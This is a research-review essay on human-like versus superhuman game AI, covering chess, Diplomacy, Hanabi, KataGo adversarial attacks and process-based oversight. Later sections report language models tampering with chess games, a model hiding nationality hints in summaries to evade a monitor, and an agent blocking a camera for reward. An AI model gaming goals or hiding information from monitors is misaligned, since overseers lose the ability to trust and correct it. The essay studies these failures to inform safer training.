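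Each searching program also played 1,000 games per setting against the same network without search. In both chess and Go, most settings improved both the program's results and its accuracy in predicting human moves. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of its games and still predicted human moves better than the network alone. A 90% score corresponds to an advantage of about 380 Elo points.

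These gains are large because a program that only imitates people plays worse than they do. According to Jacob and colleagues, Maia 1900 plays hundreds of points below the players it learned from, except in very fast games. Go networks that learned from top players also reached only a middling expert level. A network that picks the most natural-looking move doesn't calculate ahead as strong players do. A little search supplies some of that calculation, which makes the program both better and more like a strong human. The results in the table fit this explanation, since Maia 1100 gained only 0.2 points from search and Maia 1900 gained 1.1.

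We can learn little from these results about a program that is already superhuman, because both the policy and the values in the chess experiments came from Maia, and so ultimately from human games. The programs were improving towards the level of the people they imitated. Hamade and colleagues' Tree agent, which also adds search to Maia, was much weaker than Leela when each played alone.

### Does the same hold above human level?

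Monroe and colleagues conclude from their work on Chessformer that "human compatibility and task performance need not be opposing goals". Chessformer excels at both, but in separate programs. Maia-3 learned from human games, while Leela-CF, a network of the same design built for playing strength, learned from games that Leela had played against itself. Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with Leela-CF than with an older network of similar size, and versions of Leela with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. But the comparison of how well programs predict human moves doesn't include Leela-CF, and the comparison of playing strength doesn't include Maia-3. The results therefore show that one design can serve either goal, but not that the same moves can serve both.

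UniMaia comes a little closer, because it starts from a network that the engine Leela uses to play well. Siu and Istead left that network unchanged and added a second one that adjusts its output according to a written request, for instance for a certain opening or playing strength. Before training, the adjustment is zero and the program plays like Leela's network. After training on human games, it predicts people's moves about as well as some programs built for that purpose, so what an engine has learned evidently helps with predicting people. Still, the training pulls the program towards human moves, and Siu and Istead judge it by how well it matches them.

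Another possibility is to set Maia-3 to a rating that no person has. Maia-3 represents a rating as a mixture of two learned inputs, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so it can be set to 4000. There are no human games at that level, so the program has to extrapolate. Carlson (2026) found in *Matilda* that Maia-3's use of the rating is already unreliable above 2600. Similarly, Allie without search performed at only 2260 when Zhang and colleagues set it to 2500.

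Carlson's own program, Matilda, is the most relevant recent attempt, because it combines a human policy with a superhuman engine. It works in three steps:

1. Maia-3 lists the 16 moves that it considers most likely for a person of the given rating.
2. Stockfish evaluates these moves.
3. A small network, trained on human games, uses the evaluations to raise or lower the probability of each move.

In blitz games by Lichess players rated above 3000, Matilda predicted moves with 66.1% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3. Below 2800, it improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 1%. Carlson trained another version without Stockfish's evaluations, and it gained only about half a percent at any level above 2800, so the evaluations account for most of the improvement. They helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. In Go, search improved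 a similar program's predictions of professionals' moves but not of amateurs' moves.

These results extend Jacob and colleagues' finding to the strongest human players. The better people play, the more an engine's evaluations help to predict their moves, and the less human-likeness conflicts with strength. The evidence for the strongest players is limited because it comes from a single-author preprint with only 105 players in the group above 3000. Human games at this level are hard to find. Before Carlson filtered his samples, between 76% and 98% of the data above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules.

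Matilda is trained to predict what elite players did, not to play at a superhuman level. When Stockfish's best move is one that no person would find, Matilda should learn to rank it low. Carlson's main experiments measure prediction, not game results, so they give no estimate of how much strength Stockfish loses by using the human policy.

The list of 16 moves included the move played in 99.7% of decisions by players above 3000, and a program that always played Stockfish's top choice from it would probably be extremely strong. Such a program might still not play like a human. Monroe and colleagues cautiously estimate that there are 20 legal moves on average, so a list of 16 must often include moves that hardly anyone would play. A better test would let Stockfish choose among only the two or three moves humans are most likely to play, or use its evaluations as Q with Maia-3 as the anchor policy,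 and measure playing strength as the restriction tightens. The components for this test exist, and Carlson notes that KataGo can already combine a network trained on human games with its superhuman search to play Go in a human style.

Such an experiment would also need a measure of human-likeness other than move-matching accuracy. Below the top level, researchers can compare a program with people who play as well as it does, but a superhuman program has no human equals. Move-matching accuracy counts each of its improvements on the best players' moves as an error, whether a grandmaster had considered and rejected the move or no player would ever have thought of it. A supervisor would find the first kind of move much easier to judge. To tell the two kinds apart, researchers could use the probability that a model of elite players assigns to the move, or ask strong players to list the moves they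 would consider before showing them the program's choice.

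## Games in which success depends on human partners

A chess program can win without anyone understanding its moves, because it doesn't need the other player's cooperation. Other games do require cooperation. In Diplomacy, a board game about European powers before the First World War, players need allies to make progress, and in the card game Hanabi everyone is on the same team. A program that plays these games with people will do badly if they misread its moves, even if it plays superbly with copies of itself.

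### Why self-play is enough in chess but not here

When two players compete and one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play moves a program towards an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that a player who follows such a strategy in a balanced game will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. For example, someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. A program that has found an equilibrium therefore doesn't need to know how people play.

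Cooperation removes this guarantee. Suppose two allies in Diplomacy want to capture a province. One unit must attack and the other must support it with an order that matches the attack exactly. The allies write their orders at the same time and cannot talk. Under convention A, the northern unit attacks and the southern one supports it. Under convention B, they swap roles. In the table, each ally scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

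| | Partner follows A | Partner follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Program follows A | 1 | 0 |
| Program follows B | 0 | 1 |

The conventions are equally good. A program that practises with itself will settle on one of them, perhaps because of the random numbers at the start of training, and score 1 every time. If it settles on B and then plays with people who all follow A, its score falls from 1 to 0. Further self-play would not help, because the program already has a perfect score with its own copy. Bakhtin and colleagues note that even unlimited computing power would not solve the problem, since a complex game may have any number of conventions and people use only a few of them. Language is their clearest example, since a program that invented its own way of sending messages would almost certainly not end up with English.

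### Diplomacy without human games

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. If the game ends in a draw, researchers usually divide the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. Most of the research uses "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages and have to infer one another's intentions from moves.

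Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play, without human data. They first tested it on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical adjustment for luck, even though its opponents could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Another program trained specifically to beat DORA scored about 90% against it, which shows that DORA was still far from a true equilibrium even though it could beat top players.

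The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, adds search to a policy and value function learned from human games. The "human-started" program also began with networks trained on human games, then improved through self-play.

| Single program | Six copies of | Score of the single program |
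|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below an equal share (14.3%) among six SearchBots, but SearchBot did much worse among six DORAs, so weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's low score. The two training runs of DORA are better evidence of incompatible conventions. They used the same method with different random numbers, yet each version did badly among copies of the other. The program whose self-play had a human-like starting point did very well among SearchBots, so the starting point can affect which conventions self-play reaches.

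Bakhtin and colleagues conclude only that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game of Diplomacy. Having more than two players does not fully explain the difficulty, since self-play has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players have little need of allies. Unfamiliar conventions do not always prevent a program from doing well in Diplomacy. DORA, for example, scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people.

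### piKL-hedge

Jacob and colleagues kept a program's search close to human play. Monte Carlo tree search does not suit simultaneous orders, so they adapted a method called hedge, which simulates the same turn many times. After each simulation, hedge raises the probability of orders that would have done well against the other players' choices and lowers the probability of the rest. The program then plays its average policy over all the simulations. Their version, piKL-hedge, adds the KL penalty for departing from an anchor policy learned from human games. It considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and looks one turn ahead.

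The researchers tested how well the program predicted people's orders in 226 human games, and how it scored in 700 games against six copies of the anchor policy. With a fairly strong penalty (λ = 0.1), it predicted orders about as well as the anchor policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.001), it predicted about 6% better and scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty. A mild pull towards human play therefore seems to have improved both prediction and score. For comparison, DORA predicted only 29.1% of people's orders.

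Jacob and colleagues also filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs, some of which imitated people. piKL-hedge averaged 32.9%, while a similar search without the penalty averaged 31.3%. Each figure had a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. All the opponents in these experiments were programs, so the approach still had to be tested with human players.

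### Diplodocus against people

Bakhtin and colleagues next built the penalty into self-play, in a program called Diplodocus. In its simulations, the other players have different values of λ, so some follow human habits more closely than others. Diplodocus plans for partners who behave like people, but it chooses its own orders with a very low λ (0.0001 after the first turn), so it hardly imitates people itself. Its two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, are named after the lower of the two values of λ that each used in training.

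The tournament consisted of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour, because prizes might have encouraged them to collude. The programs were DORA, BRBot and the two versions of Diplodocus, and each played 50 games. BRBot was trained to get the best results among programs that imitate people, with no penalty for playing differently from them.

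| Program | Rank among 43 participants with at least five games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% |

Because the standard errors are 3 or 4 points, Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot was clearer in a larger set of games between programs, where the versions of Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players also judged tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

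DORA's 13% is close to the average of 14.3%. Self-play had produced a program that beat top players one on one but was only ordinary in a game with six people. BRBot shows that a program can do well with people without playing like them, although it learned from human games what to expect.

### Cicero

Cicero, a program from Meta, played the version of Diplomacy in which people negotiate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) write in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that success depends on building trust in a game that encourages players to trust nobody. If a program's messages don't fit the situation, people may ask it to explain itself, or they may look for another ally.

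Cicero has a planning module and a language model. The planning module uses the board, the conversation so far and how people usually play to predict what each player will do, then chooses Cicero's orders. Its policy and value functions come from self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. The language model was trained on 12.9 million messages people sent in 40,408 online games. It is given the planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to, and writes a message that fits both. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with that player's help, it may ask for support there. Cicero revises the plan whenever it sends or receives a message. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would give away too much.

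Experts checked the model's unfiltered messages in 126 situations. About 93% of the messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but not the plan.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. It faced 82 human opponents, according to Meta. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Gizmodo reports that it also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, and that the researchers found no messages suggesting that players thought they were facing an AI.

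Cicero played strongly in the league, but its results there are not evidence of superhuman play. They also can't show how much of its success came from the penalty for unusual behaviour, because planning and fluent messages must have contributed too.

### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Hanabi is a purer test of cooperation. Players build five piles, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. They can see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Each card played correctly earns a point, up to 25. Three wrong cards end the game, and under the usual rules the team then scores zero.

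If two players have agreed to point out a colour only when the card is safe to play, the hint "this card is green" also means "play this card". Programs trained by self-play develop many such conventions, often strange ones. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that hinted at one colour to mean "discard your first card", while a program from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Programs trained this way averaged 23.97 points with themselves but only 2.52 with partners from other runs.

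Hu and colleagues looked for a way to train AI to coordinate with strangers without the obvious remedy of training on human games. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both pull the same one. An AI trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores nothing with a stranger who has settled on another. If both players pick from the nine at random, they each average 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both players can single out from the rules.

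Their method, Other-Play, leads programs to choices of this kind. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so during training they are randomly relabelled for each player, and one player's red may be the other's blue. A private code that depends on a particular colour stops working, and training favours strategies that survive the relabelling. Combined with another training technique, Other-Play raised the average score of separately trained programs playing together from 17.65 to 22.07.

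Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club. Each played one game with the Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program, without being told how either worked. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. In 20 comparisons, each using the same shuffled deck for both programs, Other-Play scored higher in 15, lower in three and the same in two. Three wrong cards ended 45% of the games with Other-Play and 85% of those with self-play. The researchers let these teams keep their points, but under the usual rules they would have scored zero, and the self-play program could have averaged at most 3.75. The self-play program had scored 20.99 with partners from other training runs of the same method, so a high score with similar programs did not guarantee a high score with people.

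### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play prevents only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. Two programs can still learn a convention that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by changing how a program interprets its partner's moves. At the first level of training, the program treats every past move as if the partner had chosen it at random, so a green hint shows only that the card is green. Training still assumes that both players will use this information well later, so giving useful hints remains worthwhile.

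Hu and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob can't. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Pairs trained together use the light as a code and gain 10. When the researchers mixed partners from different training runs, about half the pairs gained 10 and half lost 10, because the light meant "dog" to some and "cat" to others. Agents trained with first-level Off-Belief Learning remove the barrier and gain 5 with any partner from another run.

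The method can then bring back some conventions in a controlled way. A second-level program interprets past moves as if a first-level program had made them, a third-level program as if a second-level program had, and so on. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Clone Bot imitates people from a board game website.

| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With Clone Bot |
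|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play programs had a different network design, so the comparison with them is rough. Three of the methods score almost the same when playing with themselves, but with Clone Bot, the human-like partner, the best of the three scores about 20 times as much as the worst. Level 4 used no human games, yet it did much better with Clone Bot than Other-Play did. But Clone Bot is only a stand-in for people, and 16.76 is well below what these programs score with one another.

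### How much human data does a partner need?

Off-Belief Learning is good evidence that a program can cooperate with human-like partners without imitating people, but it can't give a program all the information it needs about them. In the payoff table above, nothing in the rules favours A or B. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in a one-step game of this kind, where both players move at once, their method is the same as self-play and could settle on either. Putting the moves into an artificial order lets the method choose, but people may not make the same choice. Similarly, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, so a driver has to find out which side other people use.

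Programs that learned from human games have also been good partners in Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which people of varied skill played with partners they didn't know. Two such programs scored higher as partners than human experts with more than 500 hours of practice. One, like BRBot, had learned the best response to an imitation of people rather than imitating people itself. The comparison may overstate the programs' advantage, because expert players usually practise with people they know and discuss their strategies after games. The programs had also learned from a website whose players resembled the test group more than the experts did.

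People's conventions also differ between communities. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues collected nearly 150,000 games for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) from a site whose players follow a shared set of Hanabi strategies, the H-group conventions. The 1,858 two-player games they released had an average score of 23.37. No game in this sample scored below 13, so it may leave out some failures, but people who share conventions evidently do almost as well together as self-play programs do with their own copies. A program that suits these players might still confuse members of a local board game club.

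The challenge tests how well programs cooperate with models of these players. Dizdarević and colleagues built the models through imitation, then improved them through self-play with a KL penalty. Developers may train on only 3,079 of the games. The researchers tried several existing methods, including Off-Belief Learning and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that current methods still have significant difficulty. They score how well programs predict human moves as a separate, optional task, because a program can cooperate well with people without predicting their moves accurately.

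Recent work on Overcooked, a video game in which players cook meals together, aims to train programs to work with many kinds of partner. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute rounds with programs that had trained with varied and imperfect partners. The results suggest that this training also helps programs play with people, though teams that included a person generally scored lower than teams made up only of programs. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the surroundings as well as the partners and report the best results under their own test conditions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports the team's score along with participants' answers to questions about their workload, trust and satisfaction.

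### Fitting people's expectations without copying them

In these games, anyone who judges a program only by its results with people must also want it to fit human expectations. DORA lost points because it failed to match human conventions, so a rule that rewards points will penalise that failure without a separate rule about human-likeness. Supporters of result-based evaluation can easily accept this, since they only have to stop treating self-play scores as evidence of how a program will do with people.

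Fitting people's expectations is different from imitating them. Suppose that 80% of people follow convention A in the payoff table and 20% follow B. A program that always follows A succeeds 80% of the time, while one that reproduces people's mix of A and B succeeds only 68% of the time, for the same reason that varied play lowers move-matching accuracy in chess. The best partner has to predict what most people do, but it gains nothing by copying their variety or mistakes. Programs that only imitated people scored poorly in Diplomacy, averaging 7.9% or less in Jacob and colleagues' pool. In the chess teams, a copy of the weak player also made a poor senior partner.

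Games with people are slow and expensive. The Other-Play trial had 20 participants and the Diplodocus tournament had 62, while programs can play thousands of games with a model of human play such as Clone Bot. Developers who want good results with people therefore often need an accurate model to test against, even if their own program plays quite differently.

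## Whether results alone reveal a program's faults

In Hanabi, programs with excellent self-play scores did badly when they teamed up with people. A long record of wins can also hide faults in Go, even though Go has no teams. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, had such a record. Professionals and amateurs had practised with it since 2019, and it was far stronger than any of them. Researchers then trained a program with the skill of a novice that beat KataGo in nearly every game.

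### How a novice beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a program that plays superbly on average can still fail against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. The researchers trained such an opponent, called the adversary, by adapting the self-play method that had produced KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed a working copy of KataGo but not access to the network's internals. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as the adversary improved. Finally, the researchers let KataGo search further ahead.

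Their first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. A player may skip a turn, and the game is over when both players do so in a row. When KataGo played without search, this adversary lured it into skipping a turn while it was behind on points, and won 99.9% of the games. The researchers then stopped KataGo from skipping a turn as long as the result was still open, and the adversary lost every test game. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, they got a new adversary with a different method, which worked even against KataGo with search:

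| KataGo's search passes per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten percentage points. Still, 4,096 search passes already make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and ten million passes take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

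The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, also novice level. Yet under the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo would place it about 620 points above KataGo. Ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones, which is far from true of the adversary.

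### The ring of stones

A player in Go captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first places a few stones that KataGo can easily enclose, and KataGo forms a ring around them. The adversary then builds a wall around the ring, trapping it between the wall and the stones inside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside or breaking through the wall. It usually does neither, and the adversary fills the last empty points and captures the ring.

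A Go expert on the team analyzed one of these games. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary placed the inner stones from move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. According to the expert, even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for much of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

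KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network estimates the safety of a group by a local method that fails on large rings. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They changed one or two stones to open the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the public server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method to beat several more leading Go programs.

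### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such a ring. By May 2023, a new version had won all 50 of its games against the old adversary, using only 32 search passes per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version using 4,096 passes per move.

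Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this repair after KataGo had trained on rings for longer, and tested two others. In one, a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. They then trained new adversaries against all three programs.

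| Program under attack | Search passes per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with ring training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the top row got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, where the rule against repeating a position prevented KataGo from recapturing. All the other adversaries in the table used rings, though with different shapes and different stones inside. These variations look much the same to a person, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

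The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 search passes won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine rounds seem to have weakened the program's play. The original KataGo scored 66% against the repaired version when each used 4,096 search passes, an advantage of about 115 Elo points.

Since the weakness remained after a change of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never reach the positions that would expose its errors. Tseng and colleagues also mention a hybrid network by other researchers that resisted rings better but not completely.

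### What a record of wins can predict

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that people evaluate a system to predict how it will perform later. He imagines a Deep Blue that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, and asks whether such a system would be good at chess. KataGo is a real example, since its record predicted its results well against ordinary opponents but very badly against anyone who knew about the ring.

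An overall score can easily hide such a weakness. Suppose that a program scores 99% against ordinary opponents and 3% against someone who knows the trick, and that such a person turns up once in a thousand games (invented numbers). Its overall score is

0.999 × 99% + 0.001 × 3% ≈ 98.9%

Nobody would notice a drop of a tenth of a point. So if anyone ever has a reason to attack the program, tests against ordinary opponents don't represent the cases it will meet.

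Supporters of result-based evaluation can reply that results eventually exposed the fault. The researchers trained the adversary to win, and its wins showed that something was wrong with KataGo. On this view, developers only need to test against opponents trained to find weaknesses. This is good advice, but wins against known attacks give little information about the next one. The nine-round version usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, yet a new adversary that had used less than 5% as much computing power still found a way to beat it.

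### Would human-like play have prevented the fault?

Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if letting a person of ordinary skill make some of its decisions would never reliably lead to a much better result. They judge that amateurs would avoid the repaired programs' blunders "virtually 100% of the time", so none of these programs meets the standard.

Their definition assumes an all-knowing observer who chooses when to ask the person for a move. A real supervisor would have to notice the ring of stones without that help, while KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99%. KataGo's record could also make the supervisor reluctant to question its moves, as AlphaGo's record did with experts during the fourth game against Lee.

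A program with a KL penalty for departing from human play might have avoided the trap without a supervisor. When KataGo wrongly expects to win whatever it does, its values for different moves are probably close together, so even a small penalty could decide between them. Suppose that 90% of people would save the ring and 10% would play elsewhere, and that the program gives these moves values of 0.990 and 0.995. Without a penalty, it plays elsewhere and loses the ring. With λ = 0.02, the ratio of the two probabilities is

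(0.90 / 0.10) × exp((0.990 − 0.995) / 0.02) ≈ 7

and the program saves the ring about 88% of the time.

This works only if the anchor policy accurately predicts what people would do. Wu considers such rings very rare in normal play, so human games would contain few examples for training. A network trained on those games might copy people's usual moves without learning how people check whether a group is safe. If it gave the saving move a probability of only 10%, the program would save the ring about 8% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues object to such penalties more generally because distance from a reference policy does not measure how dangerous or surprising an action is, or how hard it is to supervise.

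An early version of KataGo shows that a human habit can help by accident. Partway through its training, the adversary used a different trap, in which it surrounded large groups that were not always rings. The early version was caught by this trap less often than later, stronger versions were. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save the group. Wang and colleagues found no sign that it detected the danger.

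Human judgement might be more useful for testing the program than as a model for its play. Neither Go study tried this. Their evidence about amateurs consists of expert analysis and games in which novices beat the adversary. A trial could show amateurs positions from games that KataGo won and lost, and ask them whether a particular group is safe. KataGo's network already predicts which player will own each point on the board, so researchers could compare the two answers and settle disagreements by playing the position out. This would probably cause fewer false alarms than asking amateurs which move they would play, since many sound moves look strange to them.

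### When a recorded win is not a real one

Unlike KataGo's wins, some recorded results are not genuine. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Palisade Research that some language models, told to win at chess, tampered with the game instead of playing it. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying a stated goal in a way its author did not want.

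*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds specification gaming in models from all the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially, and models did it more when they reasoned with more effort. Standard countermeasures reduced it but did not remove it. The study could not establish whether the models had learned it from similar exploits during training, because the companies do not publish their training environments.

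### Rewarding steps instead of results

Process-based evaluation tries to avoid these problems by judging a program's individual steps. Farquhar and colleagues argue that adding a score for each step to the reward for the final result isn't enough, because a program can still learn steps that look sound but prepare an unwanted result. Their method, MONA, therefore leaves later results out of each step's reward and relies on the overseer's approval instead.

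They tested the difference on artificial loan applications. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. Nationality therefore predicted the label perfectly, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

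A language model first summarised each application and then made a decision from the summary alone. It earned 1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that did not. A second language model, the monitor, read the summaries and subtracted up to 1 for any reference to nationality. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and the best average reward for such decisions is

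0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The table shows how much credit each kind of summary would earn if the model then made the best decision that the summary allowed.

| Summary | Monitor's score | Reward for the decision | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| States the nationality | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hints at it in a way the monitor misses | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

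Ordinary training favours the hidden hint. Under MONA, the hint receives no more reward than a neutral summary, so there is no training incentive to learn it.

The results matched this reasoning. After ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher called teaching a stable profession, and its summary for an otherwise identical English teacher added that someone should check her employment history. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

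The monitor had less influence than this account suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the model still used hints. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is good evidence that rewards for later results can teach a model to hide information in its steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor drove the model to hide it. The experiment also had only two steps and no human overseer.

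In another version of the experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the language model and based approval on how well that copy decided, instead of on the monitor's judgement. The hints came back, because a hint that led the copy to the right label now earned approval. MONA therefore loses most of its protection if the overseer waits to see how a step turns out before approving it.

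### What the supervisor cannot foresee

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will, almost by definition, lead to less measured reward than ordinary training, because it excludes good plans that the supervisor cannot foresee. They write that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

A program trained with MONA can still outplay its supervisor. Suppose the approval for each move equals the result an expert would achieve by taking over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a program which always picks the move with the highest total of reward and approval does at least as well as the expert. Unlike an imitation of the expert, which would repeat the expert's bad choices, this program can replace them with moves that lead to better results.

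How much strength is lost depends on what the overseer approves. In the strictest form, overseers ask how well they could finish the task themselves after the program's step. A club player would then rate the rook sacrifice that needs nine precise moves poorly, much as the Expector avoided moves its junior could not follow up. In a looser form, overseers assume the program will continue and judge only whether the step is useful. The club player might then approve the sacrifice if they could see the attack, even if they could not carry it out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser form to be the right choice in many cases.

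Developers can also let a program learn from results a few steps ahead. In one experiment, an agent in a small simulated world had to push one box into a hole. It could earn extra reward by blocking the camera that watched the hole and then pushing in a second box. When the agent learned from results further ahead, it completed the task more reliably but also blocked the camera more often. When the supervisor's approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Developers therefore have to rely more on results when the supervisor's foresight is worse, which leaves more room for tampering.

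In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a different objection to short-sighted training. He argued that a system may learn to plan ahead while it works, even if its training never rewarded it for later results. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and claim only that MONA removes an incentive for harmful plans.

MONA would probably not have prevented KataGo's weakness against the ring, because KataGo's reward was correct and only its estimate of who was winning was wrong. An overseer who scored KataGo's moves during training could have marked down those that ignored a threatened ring, but only if such positions had come up, and they almost never did in self-play.

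## Whether human-like moves help a supervisor judge

A supervisor can penalise a bad move only if they recognise that it is bad. Supporters of human-like play assume that people do this better when a program's moves resemble their own, and that the program's bad moves will still look wrong. The evidence on both assumptions is so far indirect.

### Faults that look human

In the earlier example, a strange-looking move was faulty 14% of the time for the human-like program and 2% of the time for the unfamiliar one. This advantage disappeared when the human-like program's faulty moves looked strange only 10% of the time instead of 80%. Human-like play made sound moves look strange one-eighth as often, 5% of the time instead of 40%. It makes strangeness a better warning of a fault only if it reduces how often faulty moves look strange by a smaller factor.

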